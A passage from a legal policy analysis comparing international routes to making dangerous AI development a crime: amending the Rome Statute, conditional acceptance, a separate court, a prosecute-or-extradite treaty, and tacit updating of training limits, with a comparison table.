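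To use tacit acceptance for an AI development crime, the members would have to write it into the amendment. The article on the crime could refer to a limit in an annex and provide that a new limit takes effect unless an accepting state objects in time. A state that accepted the crime would also accept this procedure, but could still object to each change. This protects the state's consent better than putting the limit in the Elements of Crimes, where a two-thirds vote could change the limit over its objection.

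The drafters would have to decide what effect an objection has. If one objection blocked the change for everyone, a single government could keep an outdated limit in force. If an objection exempted only the state that made it, the Court would again have to apply different limits to colleagues in the same office. Putting the dispute to a vote, as the chemical weapons treaty does, would avoid both problems but bind the states that lost. Many governments would probably resist that, as they did in 1998 over the annex of prohibited weapons.

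Criminal law also needs more notice than inspections do. An inspector can order a laboratory to pause on the day a limit changes, but a court cannot fairly convict its staff for a training run that was legal when they completed it. The 180-day delay would give companies time to adapt, and judges could apply the new limit only to work done after it took effect. Some constitutions require parliament to define crimes, and a government bound by such a rule might object simply because 90 days was too short to pass a law.

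### How the routes compare

The times in this table are rough estimates. The times in the first two rows run from adoption and are based on earlier amendments. The time for a separate court runs from the first public proposal, and the time for a national-prosecution treaty runs from when it opens for signature.

| Route | States needed | Reach over the United States and China | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
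| Amend Article 121(5), then add the crime | 110 members for the change, then each state that accepts the crime | Their nationals' work in accepting states | 12 years at the pace of the Rome Statute's ratifications, over 40 at that of the Article 124 deletion |
| Set conditions in the amendment | Whatever the drafters choose; 30 for aggression | The same, or none if the members repeat the Kampala understanding | About 8 years, as for aggression |
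| Create a separate court | A few in law; more than 16 to run the tribunal for Ukraine | Their nationals' work in the founding states | 5 years or more |
| Oblige states to prosecute or extradite | The United States and China, with most chip-making countries | Full if they join; otherwise mainly people who travel to a party | 2 to 4 years, going by the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties |
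| Update limits by tacit acceptance | No new ratifications once a treaty allows it | None beyond the treaty's own | Under 2 years for each change, as in 2019 |

Amending Article 121(5) is the least promising option because it needs the most states to agree, would take the longest, and still would not cover American and Chinese laboratories. Attaching conditions to acceptance is easier and could persuade hesitant governments to accept, but only if the sponsors set a target they can reach without the United States and China.

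A separate court would suit a small group of states that wanted to enforce a ban at home and were willing to pay for the court, but they would have to consider what it could do that their own courts could not. Ukraine needed an international tribunal partly so that its judgment of a hostile power's leaders would be seen as legitimate, whereas British judges don't need that help to try a company director in London.

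Only the treaty route could cover the places where most advanced AI work happens, and it depends entirely on the two governments that would have to give up the most. *An International Agreement* acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. The estimate of two to four years leaves out the time needed to persuade them. If they agreed, the treaty could include penalties and tacit updates from the start, and the ICC's members could later add a matching crime to the Rome Statute for conduct that most of the world had already banned.
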